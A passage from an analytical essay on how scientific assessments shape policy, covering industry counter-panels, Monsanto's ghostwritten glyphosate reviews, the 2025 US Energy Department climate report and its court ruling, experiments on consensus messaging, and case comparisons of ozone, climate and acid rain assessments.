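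Santer and about forty other scientists replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the IPCC expected him to, and that the chapter still discussed uncertainty at length. They were right about the substance, and their hostile critics had not found a mistake in the science. But the critics had exposed a real weakness in procedure, because the IPCC's rules on late revisions were vague. In 1999 the IPCC introduced review editors to check how authors handle comments.

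The coalition's own technical advisers had meanwhile drafted a primer for its members. They wrote that the theories of climate sceptics "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming caused by greenhouse gases. The coalition removed the section containing this statement before distributing the primer, and the section became public only through a later lawsuit over car emissions.

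The campaign probably did not change the outcome on Kyoto, since the senators who voted against the treaty's terms in 1997 had not disputed the IPCC's findings. According to a State Department official's 2001 briefing notes for a meeting with the coalition, President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". The notes date from the time, but officials tend to flatter lobbyists, and the input may have concerned cost more than science.

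### A panel that copied the IPCC

The physicist Fred Singer founded the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), whose name resembled the IPCC's. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago, published the panel's first report in 2008 under the title *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*. In the preface, Singer compared climate policy with surgery and asked, "wouldn't you want a second opinion?" Later volumes ran to about a thousand pages and, like the IPCC's reports, had summaries for policymakers. Heartland released a volume on physical science in September 2013, ten days before the IPCC released its own.

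The comparison with surgery leaves out how a patient chooses the second doctor. A second opinion is useful because the second doctor might agree with the first. Singer's panel was unlikely to confirm the IPCC's conclusions, because he had long disputed them and chose collaborators who shared his view.

In 2013, after a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had translated some of the panel's work, Heartland presented the translation as an endorsement. The centre publicly called the claim false. The NIPCC had no evident effect on the treaty talks, because governments had approved the IPCC's summaries themselves and had no reason to replace them with a think tank's. The panel was more useful to politicians and commentators who already opposed climate policy and wanted a long report to cite.

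### Monsanto's panel and a retracted review

Monsanto's consulting firm, Intertek, recruited a panel of 16 experts. In September 2016 the panel published five articles in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, labelled an "independent review", and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed their manuscripts before submission.

Emails released in the Roundup lawsuits contradicted this. William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, had gone through a draft marking "what I think should stay, what can go". Monsanto had also paid two of the panellists directly as consultants. In 2018 the journal published corrections and an expression of concern but did not retract the articles.

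In one of the emails, from 2015, Heydens proposed that Monsanto write another paper and let outside experts "edit & sign their names so to speak". He recalled that the company had handled a 2000 review by Williams, Kroes and Munro the same way. That review had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and regulators and other scientists had cited it for years. In late 2025, eight years after the emails became public, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted it. The editor cited apparent undisclosed writing by Monsanto employees, possible undisclosed payments, and the authors' reliance on the company's unpublished studies when others were available.

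The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. European and American regulators also had the original animal studies and might have reached the same conclusion without the review. But anyone who treated the review and the 2016 panel as independent confirmation of Monsanto's data counted the company's opinion more than once.

### The US government's climate report of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration commissioned a counter-assessment of its own. It wanted to repeal the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding", the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This finding was the legal basis for the EPA's limits on emissions from vehicles, and similar findings supported its limits for power plants and oil wells.

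Chris Wright, the energy secretary, picked five well-known critics of mainstream climate science to write the report: the atmospheric scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. In his foreword, reproduced in *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025) on Curry's blog, Climate Etc., Wright called them "a diverse team of independent experts" and said that media coverage exaggerated the problem. They wrote the report in about two months, according to Carbon Brief. The Energy Department released it on 29 July 2025 alongside the EPA's proposal to repeal the finding.

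The panel's agreement is evidence of how Wright selected its members. If one climate expert in ten held such views, five experts chosen at random would all hold them about once in 100,000 draws. Readers therefore have to judge the report on its arguments rather than on the number or standing of its authors.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Dessler and Kopp, found the DOE Climate Working Group's report not scientifically credible (*Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, 2025). The American Meteorological Society listed five basic flaws in the report, including an author group too small and unrepresentative to cover the evidence (*Over 85 environmental scientists*). A National Academies review concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009 (E&E News, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*).

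Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told Inside Climate News for *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* that the report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. But she said it left out the related result that, at doubled carbon dioxide levels, wheat and rice contained about 10% less protein and 30% less of the B vitamins. Santer, the target of the 1996 attack, also objected that the report misrepresented his research, and published a peer-reviewed rebuttal with colleagues, according to *Scientists Rebut DOE Climate Report* (2026).

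The authors answered some of their critics. In Climate Etc.'s *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), Curry said several comments collected by Carbon Brief were useful and worth considering in a revision. Eight scientists at the Energy Department had criticised an early draft, and McKitrick told E&E News, in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, that the group had gone through their comments and revised the draft before release. But those reviewers worked for the department that commissioned the report, so their review can't replace an independent one.

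### The court ruling

In August 2025 two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise the government to meet openly, release their records and have a fairly balanced membership. The government argued that the Energy Department's climate working group was exempt. In December it stopped contesting the claim, and a judge ordered it to hand over the records (Clark 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026 the court declared that the Energy Department had broken the law. The court dropped the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that anyone outside the department had violated the act (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*).

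McKitrick found the case baffling, and pointed out in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (McKitrick, 2026) that Canadian politicians routinely ask groups of experts for reports. He is right that ministers everywhere do this, and the court ruled on how the department had set up the group, not on climate science. But the released emails show how closely officials had fitted the group's work to a decision. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an official telling the group in April 2025 that its "exact charge" was science relevant to the endangerment finding. Another message said that the EPA would wait for the report and use it in its rulemaking. The EPA later said that it "did not engage at all" with the group. Both statements could be true if Energy Department officials passed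 the messages on.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The EPA's proposal had cited the report 22 times, but in a footnote to the final rule, announced on 12 February 2026, the agency wrote that it "is not relying" on the report for any part of the decision because of concerns raised in public comments. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. Andrew Dessler, the climate scientist who co-edited the critical review, thought the agency could not have defended the report in court.

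The report therefore cannot have been necessary for the repeal. In April 2025, one member of the group had circulated an essay as a good explanation of why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper". The report may have helped politically while the proposal was open for comment, but it also seems to have hurt the administration's case, because it drew a lawsuit and gave scientists a reason to put detailed rebuttals on the official record.

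The final rule still depends partly on a scientific judgement. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) that the EPA considers emissions from new American vehicles too small to matter. American road vehicles emit roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. On the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 25 years of this would warm the world by about 0.02°C. But the world's fossil emissions could be divided into some 25 sources of that size, and by the same reasoning each would be too small to regulate. The EPA narrows the question much as the tobacco companies did, though it does so without a rival panel.

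States, cities and advocacy groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case, objecting that the EPA had replaced the panel's report with a new analysis that nobody had been able to comment on. Menton (2026) quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and dismisses it as a stalling tactic. In September the EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants. Johansson (2026) reports in *GHG Standards Repeal* that no court had issued a final decision on either repeal by early December.

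### Telling dissent from manufactured doubt

Official panels make mistakes, and outsiders are often well placed to find them. The 1964 committee was wrong about nicotine, and the IPCC was wrong about Himalayan glaciers. A government that treated every challenge to an assessment as propaganda would lose one of the few ways to correct such errors and would give panels less reason to check their work.

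Industry funding alone does not disqualify a dissenter. Around 2010 the physicist Richard Muller doubted the records of global temperature, partly because many weather stations were badly sited. The largest private donor to his project, Berkeley Earth, was a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company has large interests in oil. Muller's team published its data and methods, and found almost the same warming as the records he had questioned. Anthony Watts, who runs the sceptical blog Watts Up With That, had promised to accept the result even if it proved him wrong, but he rejected it when it did.

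Five questions separate these cases better than the source of the money does.

| Question | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Could the review have gone against its sponsor? | Berkeley Earth | The NIPCC |
| Do the authors say what evidence would change their minds? | DuPont's promise of 1975 to stop making CFCs | Little's reply to the 1964 report |
| Do they report results that count against them? | The medical association's 1978 report | The omission of Ebi's findings on protein |
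| Do they disclose who paid, chose and edited? | Berkeley Earth | Monsanto's 2016 panel |
| Does the sponsor believe its own case? | Wright, as far as the record shows | Brown and Williamson |

One can check critics' standard of proof by asking whether they would demand as much evidence about something nobody sells. A critic who demands randomised trials for cigarettes but not for asbestos is protecting a product. In 1959 a group of public health scientists wrote that if the findings on smoking had concerned a new agent without a large industry behind it, people would generally have regarded them as "beyond dispute".

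Peter Lee, a British statistician, co-wrote a 1986 study that put the risk of lung cancer in non-smokers married to smokers at about 1.1 times the normal level. A newspaper reported this as "no significant danger". Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, objected that one comparison in the study had only 47 patients and was compatible with anything from half the normal risk to 2.4 times it, so it could neither demonstrate an effect nor rule one out. Lee (1986), in a letter also headed *Passive smoking*, replied that he had relied on all the available evidence, not on that comparison alone. He was arguing openly about a small effect, as a scientist should. But Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, pointed out that Lee's 1992 book on the subject did not mention that he was a consultant to the tobacco industry.

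The Energy Department's report is also a mixed case. Dessler and Kopp compare its approach with the tobacco industry's, and the comparison fits the choice of authors and the selective use of evidence, but not the authors' own conduct. They signed their work, invited comments and kept defending it after the EPA had dropped it, and they appear to believe what they wrote. Sincere dissent can still serve a sponsor who has already decided what to do, so it makes sense to judge how the report was commissioned separately from its science.

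The last question in the table is the most revealing and usually the hardest to answer in time. Yeaman's 1963 memo was not widely known until the 1990s. The Energy Department's emails came out within six months of the lawsuit because a law already gave outsiders the right to see them. No such law covers a panel that a company hires, but a regulator could refuse to consider a review unless its sponsor discloses the contract, the instructions to the authors and every draft the sponsor edited.

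## Randomised experiments on telling people what scientists agree on

Rival panels can persuade people without proving anything, because many people judge a scientific claim by whether experts seem to agree on it. Psychologists have tested the opposite tactic, telling people that scientists do agree. The usual message is a single sentence stating that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Researchers choose at random who reads it, so a clear difference afterwards between readers and non-readers is an effect of the message.

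### The gateway model

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that people who receive the message first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. Under this proposal, they then become surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry more, which leads them to give more support to action.

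The experiment involved 1,104 Americans. Of these, 989 saw some version of the message, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and 115 read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions, on scales from 0 to 100, before and after. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points.

For the later links, the paper reports associations between changes. For example, each extra point in people's estimate of scientific agreement was associated with a 0.12-point increase in belief that climate change is happening. Multiplying these figures along the chain gives the total effect the model implies.

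| Outcome | Implied change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of scientists who agree | 12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.5 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 1.9 |
| Worry | 1.3 |
| Support for action | 0.5 |

So even if every link in the chain holds, a gain of nearly 13 points at the start adds only about half a point of support at the end.

### Larger trials

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in two equal groups. To disguise its purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points among people who read the message and by 0.6 among the rest. On a seven-point scale, support for action rose by 0.11 points among those who read the message and by 0.03 among the rest. The message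 had a statistically significant effect on every outcome.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

If *d* is 0.88, a randomly chosen person who read the message will score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 73% of the time. If *d* is 0.09, this happens about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

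Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues ran the largest international trial, with 10,527 people on six continents (*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, 2024). The table compares its results for the standard message with those of the 2019 experiment.

| Outcome | United States, 2019 (*d*) | 27 countries, 2024 (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of scientists who agree | 0.88 | 0.47 |
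| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The two trials' results are closer than the table suggests. The American effects were divided by the variation in how much people changed their answers, which is smaller than the variation in the answers themselves. Dividing by the variation in the answers reduces the effect on support to about 0.05 and the effects on beliefs and worry to between 0.05 and 0.12. The international participants also had less to learn, because they already thought that 85% of climate scientists agreed, compared with 67% in the American sample. This may be because they were volunteers and two-thirds of them had degrees.

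The international result is weak evidence that the message has no effect on support, though it is compatible with a *d* of up to 0.08. Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It did not increase worry or support any more than the standard message did.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The average effect was 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief in the facts themselves. The average effect on belief was 0.08 in the few experiments that researchers had registered in advance, which makes it harder to report only the successes. The difference could be due to chance.

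*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine climate studies with 12,975 participants and found a statistically significant effect on support for action. This barely contradicts the international trial, since a statistically significant effect can still be tiny.

### Are the later links causal?

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalysed the 2015 data and objected that random assignment had tested only the first link. The evidence for the other links was correlational and came from the whole sample, including people who had never seen the message. When Kahan compared the two groups directly, belief that climate change was happening rose only 2.5 points more among those who saw the message than among those who didn't, and support for action rose 2.1 points more. Both differences could have been due to chance.

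Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that a message can act through a chain of intermediate steps even when its total effect is too small to detect. They attributed the unclear results to the small control group and pointed to their repeat of the experiment with 6,301 people. Kahan considered it poor practice to enlarge a sample until a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

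Both sides are partly right. A large sample is the proper way to measure a small effect, and the 2019 comparison of support does not depend on the chain, because participants were randomly assigned to read the message or not. But Kahan was right that the 2015 experiment had not shown an effect on support, and the later trials have confirmed that any such effect is small.

Research on vaccines gives another reason to doubt the later links. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by about 10 points. People who perceived more agreement were also more likely to support vaccination, but the experiments did not show that raising perceived agreement increased support. In *When experts matter*, which tested 5,087 people in Spain, no version of the message changed beliefs about vaccines. Misconceptions about genetically modified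 food were common, and a message on that topic made people more likely to think it safe and less likely to support a ban. Telling people about a consensus may therefore matter most when they have not already heard of it.

Some of the gain in perceived consensus may also come from participants remembering the figure they were shown. Nearly a third of those who saw the message in 2015 afterwards gave exactly 97% as their estimate. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses the 2019 and 2024 trials and argues that participants really had corrected a mistaken belief. Memory could hardly explain the changes in worry, since the message did not mention worry, but some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

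### Does the message backfire among conservatives?

Kahan also theorised that consensus messages might fail because people tend to trust experts whose conclusions suit their group. An American conservative whose friends all reject climate policy has little to gain from accepting the science and might lose standing with them. On this view, telling people about the consensus could push liberals and conservatives further apart.

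The pooled data do not support this prediction. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. The average effect on climate attitudes was 0.09. It was 0.11 among liberals, 0.08 among moderates and 0.06 among conservatives, and these differences were not statistically significant. With only 20 samples, the analysis could have missed a real difference between the groups, but a backfire would require a negative effect among conservatives, and the estimate for them was positive.

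In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than liberals did, probably because they had started lower. Their own beliefs did not change more than liberals' did. In one earlier experiment, the message had backfired among Americans with strong free-market views, but the same researchers could not reproduce this in a larger sample. Some conservatives find the message irritating or manipulative. According to Rode and colleagues, this makes them resist the message but does not move their beliefs in the opposite direction.

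Kahan also doubted that laboratory results would hold in ordinary life, where people hear competing messages and have reasons to side with their group. This objection has held up better. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov, which Kahan cites, the message made people more likely to think that humans were changing the climate, but it did not increase their support for specific policies. Six months later, even the change in belief had faded.

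The question about support in the gateway experiments was also easy, because it asked whether "people" should do more or less to reduce climate change without mentioning a law, a tax or a price. In the earlier calculation of when a government should act, a consensus message can raise the estimated probability of harm but doesn't change the cost of acting, which was the American senators' main objection to Kyoto.

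Defenders of consensus messages reply, fairly, that a sentence costs almost nothing to send and can reach millions of people. If support follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves at most 2 people in 100 from one side of a question to the other. That could decide a close referendum, but it would not have changed a Senate vote of 95 to 0.

### Reported dissent and advance warnings

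Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied how much agreement among scientists they reported to survey respondents, and found that even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. In pooled experiments on a range of scientific topics, reporting disagreement had an average effect of about −0.12 standard deviations, roughly the same size as the gain in belief from a consensus message. An organisation may therefore be able to offset an assessment's effect on public belief just by making scientists look divided.

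*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested the two kinds of message together on more than 2,000 Americans. The misleading message came from a real petition, which claimed that over 31,000 American scientists saw no convincing evidence of dangerous human-caused warming.

| What people saw | Change in estimated scientific agreement (points) |
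|---|---|
| The consensus message | About +20 |
| The petition | About −9 |
| The consensus message, then the petition | About 0 |
| The same, with a general warning before the petition | About +6.5 |
| The same, with a detailed warning before the petition | About +13 |

The general warning told people that some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make scientists seem divided. The detailed warning added facts about the petition, including that fewer than 1% of signatories had a background in climate science and that some names were fake. The detailed warning preserved about two-thirds of the consensus message's effect, but a government can write one only if it knows what the other side is about to claim. People also read the warning just before the petition, whereas a real campaign may come months later. These figures cover only the first link in the chain, where effects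 are largest.

Misinformation may have less predictable effects than accurate messages. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports that false claims about the consensus reduced support for action, but that it was harder to predict which intermediate beliefs they would change. The samples were not representative.

### From the public to officials

Researchers can also run experiments on people who hold office. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes on time. Learning about the research affected policy itself, making a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the letters were cheap and brought in money, so the mayors had few reasons to refuse. Governments have more reason to refuse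 when an assessment calls for an expensive change, such as giving up coal.

Experiments that tell members of the public what scientists agree on cannot settle how much an assessment matters to a government. Even the control groups have lived with IPCC reports since 1990, so the experiments measure only the effect of reading one more sentence about the consensus. Participants also read that sentence without knowing who else has seen it. The experiments therefore miss any effect of people knowing that others have the same information, which may have been part of what influenced DuPont when the ozone findings became public.

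Governments could also use the historical reports whether or not the public had changed its mind. The FTC could base its warning rule on the smoking report, and climate negotiators could cite figures that other delegations had already accepted.

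## Studies that compare cases

If telling people that scientists agree does so little to increase their support for policy, agreement may also matter less to governments than the founders of the IPCC assumed. Scholars have examined this mainly by comparing ozone with climate, two problems with similar science but very different policy results.

### Did agreement among scientists make the difference?

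Haas and Benedick attribute much of the success on ozone to unified scientific assessment. In Grundmann's summary of their view, sceptics lost influence only because scientists could speak with "one voice". He replies that consensus is not necessary, because governments agreed to ambitious rules on ozone while the science was still uncertain.

His argument works well against the idea that governments need certainty, but less well against Haas and Benedick, because scientists can agree on how uncertain they are. The negotiators in Montreal had *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the joint review that Robert Watson had promoted. The science was uncertain but the assessment was unified, so the ozone case cannot show what governments would have done without a unified assessment.

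The 1978 American ban on most CFC aerosols is better evidence for Grundmann's view. Regulators acted on disputed models, years before the joint review. A 1977 law let the EPA control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger health or welfare, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. The ban also cost little, since other sprays and roll-on deodorants were already on sale.

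Grundmann instead credits publicity and pressure from leading countries. He found that in the weeks before the Montreal Protocol, the *New York Times* ran eight articles on ozone and the whole German press ran two. American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. He thinks the IPCC made a similar campaign on climate harder, because outspoken scientists supported its cautious consensus and left the public argument to sceptics.

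The evidence for this is mixed. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites an American poll from the winter after the Montreal Protocol in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. Grundmann's own counts show that around the Kyoto conference the *New York Times* ran 53 stories on the greenhouse effect and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* ran 50, although the American and German governments took very different positions. He calls his lesson about the IPCC speculative. The experiments on reported dissent suggest that more public disagreement among scientists could have reduced support for climate policy.

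### The explanation from costs and benefits

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that both outcomes depended largely on what the United States expected to gain. He reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All parties act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
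| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancers and cataracts up to 2165. Unlike the countries in the earlier two-country calculation, the United States gained from acting whatever other countries did, although acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The estimates rest on guesses about the distant future, but acting alone would still have broken even if the EPA had overstated its benefits by a factor of 65.

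Sunstein reports that influential studies suggested the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if every party complied. An assessment of what causes warming could not change that result by itself.

Costs also help to explain why Britain and the United States swapped roles. Britain resisted CFC controls while its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, was earning foreign exchange from exports. By 1990 the company saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community wanted a timetable for ending production. Britain could more easily favour cuts in greenhouse gases because its emissions had already fallen as coal mines closed. Britain's change of position on CFCs between 1987 and 1990 is better evidence that costs matter than the comparison of the two treaties, because the country and the problem stayed the same, although the ozone science had also advanced.

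Industry structure also made it easier for governments to act on ozone than on climate. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, whereas nearly every economic activity emits greenhouse gases. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Sunstein draws on, puts more weight on enforcement. The Montreal Protocol included trade sanctions, which made it harder for production to move abroad.

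It is less clear that the calculation itself drove American policy. Benedick recalled that a study by the president's economic advisers was "a major break" in a dispute within the administration. But the Senate had already voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to stand by the "original position" of the United States, which included eventually eliminating the chemicals almost entirely. The study probably saved a position the United States already held. Sunstein also says the 1988 Ozone Trends Panel helped pave the way to the 1987 treaty, which cannot be right because the treaty came first. Responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems.

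The estimate of cancers prevented depended on scientists' forecasts of ozone loss, so costs and science are not really rival explanations. Costs can also change. Pielke argues that the threat of regulation encouraged companies to develop substitutes, which then made regulation easier.

Grundmann's work illustrates how hindsight can make a solved problem look simpler than it did at the time. In 2002 he rejected the claim that ozone had been a simple problem, pointing out that six months before Montreal the chairman of the talks thought a cut of only 10 to 20% was feasible over the next decade. In 2018, however, he called ozone a "tame" problem and climate a "wicked" one. This is a useful distinction between problems that have a clear solution and those that governments can manage but never finally solve.

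### An assessment that missed its law

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from coal-fired power plants and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the problem for ten years and recommend what to do. According to Schindler's *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992), the programme involved more than 3,000 scientists and cost about $570 million.

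NAPAP planned assessments for 1985, 1987 and 1989. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Acid Rain* (1987) that NAPAP had not yet issued the first. A new research director had decided to rework the document, and several agencies had to review it. By the end of the 1985 fiscal year, NAPAP had spent $6.7 million on assessments, equal to about 5% of its research funding since 1982. It had also cut back its economic analysis, although the law required it to evaluate economic effects.

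NAPAP's first assessment came out in 1987, with a summary that presented the problem as small. Schindler, a Canadian lake scientist, objected that the assessment counted lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5. Studies had already found harm to living things below pH 6, which is ten times less acidic than pH 5. In his own experiment, a lake lost about a third of its species when its pH fell from 6.5 to 5.05, yet NAPAP would have counted it as undamaged. NAPAP's director, Laurence Kulp, resigned, and a NAPAP representative retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

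Under a new director, NAPAP accepted the pH 6 threshold and opened its work to outside review. Its findings did not fully support either side. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported in June that air pollution had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, but that only 4% of the lakes sampled were acidic and that crops showed no harm. By then the House of Representatives had passed its clean air bill by 401 votes to 21. In *Acid Rain*, Kulp described the bills before Congress as a "crash effort" to halve sulphur emissions from coal plants at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Senate approved the final version in October by 89 to 10, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 636* (1990).

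In *NAPAP*, Russell judged the programme's influence on the law to be "virtually nil". He blamed poor assessment, late communication and politicians who wanted a law more than an explanation. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* instead presents the law as NAPAP's legacy, but the order of events only weakly supports this.

Janetos, who managed acid rain research at the EPA, takes a position between these two in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*. He recalls that officials mainly wanted to know how much damage there was and whether it would get worse. Most of the early money had gone to studying the atmosphere. Surveys of lakes and streams later supplied useful figures on the damage, but few details of the atmospheric research entered the debate on the law.

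Congress would probably have passed much the same law in 1990 without NAPAP, and might have acted sooner. Schindler says that Reagan administration officials used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both generous research funding and delay. If he is right, NAPAP's largest effect on policy may have been to help justify delay before it had reported any findings.

### A model that negotiators used

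In the same period, European governments were negotiating how much each country should cut its sulphur emissions, and scientists built an assessment around that question. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria developed a computer model called RAINS, which combined emissions, the cost of reducing them, and where the pollution came down. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes it as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, the 1994 sulphur protocol.

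The negotiators started from "critical loads", which *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* defines as the most acid that soils and waters can receive without a higher probability of damage. Suppose a lake district can tolerate 15 units of sulphur a year. Countries A and B each emit 100 units, and 20 of A's units and 5 of B's land on the lakes, so deposition must fall by 10. If both countries cut by the same percentage, each must cut 40%, or 80 units in total. If A alone cuts 50 units, the lakes get the same protection. If each unit costs the same to remove, the second plan is more than a third cheaper, but A pays for all of it.

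Negotiators could use such a model to test their own proposals. IVL, a Swedish research institute, says the treaty's own scientific bodies created trust because scientists heard which questions the negotiators had left open. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the arrangement improved both salience and legitimacy. But both institutes took part in this work and have reason to value it. The model clearly shaped how governments discussed dividing the cuts, but this does not prove that they cut more than they would have without it. Congress also had a different task from that of the European negotiators, because it could impose a limit on every state.

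### Six conditions

The table compares these two cases with those in earlier sections. "Legal power" means that someone able to act was waiting for the findings. "Calendar" means that repeated reports were tied to scheduled decisions. A question mark means that there is too little evidence to judge.

| Case | New finding | Legal power | Affordable substitutes | Divided industry | Counter-assessment | Calendar | What followed |
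|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 1964 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | A federal warning |
| Ozone, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | DuPont's phase-out, a stricter treaty |
| IPCC full reports | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Treaties with modest cuts |
| Stern, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | A law promised before publication |
| 1.5°C report in Britain, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | No | Yes | A net zero law |
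| IARC on sunbeds, 2009 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Bans and age limits |
| IARC on glyphosate, 2015 | No | Partly | ? | No | Yes | No | Lawsuits, a blocked warning |
| NAPAP, 1990 | Yes | No | Partly | ? | No | No | A law largely without it |
| European sulphur model, 1994 | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | A sulphur agreement |

Several entries are debatable:

- **Smoking.** Filtered cigarettes were a substitute in the shops, but nobody had established that they were safer.
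- **Ozone.** The substitutes were still some years from the market in 1988. The "partly" for a counter-assessment refers to the producers' group that was reanalysing the panel's data.
- **The IPCC.** One row covers more than thirty years, during which clean energy became much cheaper and some companies changed sides. BP, for example, came out for gradual emission cuts in 1997.
- **Sunbeds.** The "yes" for substitutes means only that people can do without a tan.
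- **NAPAP.** Congress was waiting for findings in 1980, but by 1989 it was writing a law without them. NAPAP also had a calendar on paper, which it missed.

The table rules out some simple claims. Governments can act without a new finding, since the smoking report and the sunbed classification mostly summarised known research. NAPAP shows that a new finding is not enough to make them act. A counter-assessment does not always prevent action, since the cigarette warning went ahead despite one. Legal power is the most suggestive column, because official action that used the findings usually came from someone who was already waiting for them. But that person is easy to identify after the action and much harder to identify beforehand.

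Scheduling assessments before treaty meetings may also help lead governments to act. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) presents the ozone panels' findings alongside the decisions that followed. Before the 1992 meeting, for example, the panels identified methyl bromide, a pesticide, as a significant ozone destroyer and found that a virtual phase-out of CFCs was feasible by 1995–97. Governments then added methyl bromide to the treaty and brought the phase-out dates forward. However, panel members edited the synthesis, so it may overstate their influence, and governments might have tightened the rules at a scheduled meeting anyway.

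Nine cases are too few to rank six conditions, which have 64 possible combinations even if every answer is yes or no. Ozone and climate, the pair usually compared, differ in almost every column, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

A condition can also appear to explain the results by chance. Suppose that a condition has no effect and a coin toss decides whether it is present in each case. If two of its nine entries are doubtful enough to read either way, and one exception is allowed among the other seven, it will appear to explain the results one time in 16. With six such conditions, at least one will appear to explain them about one time in three.

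More careful coding also cannot remove the bias from choosing famous cases. If many forgotten reports also had a regulator ready to act and cheap substitutes, those conditions matter less than they appear to in the table. A fairer test would take every assessment that one body published in a given year, have people who do not know the outcomes judge the conditions, and only then look up what governments did.

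## The first international assessments of AI

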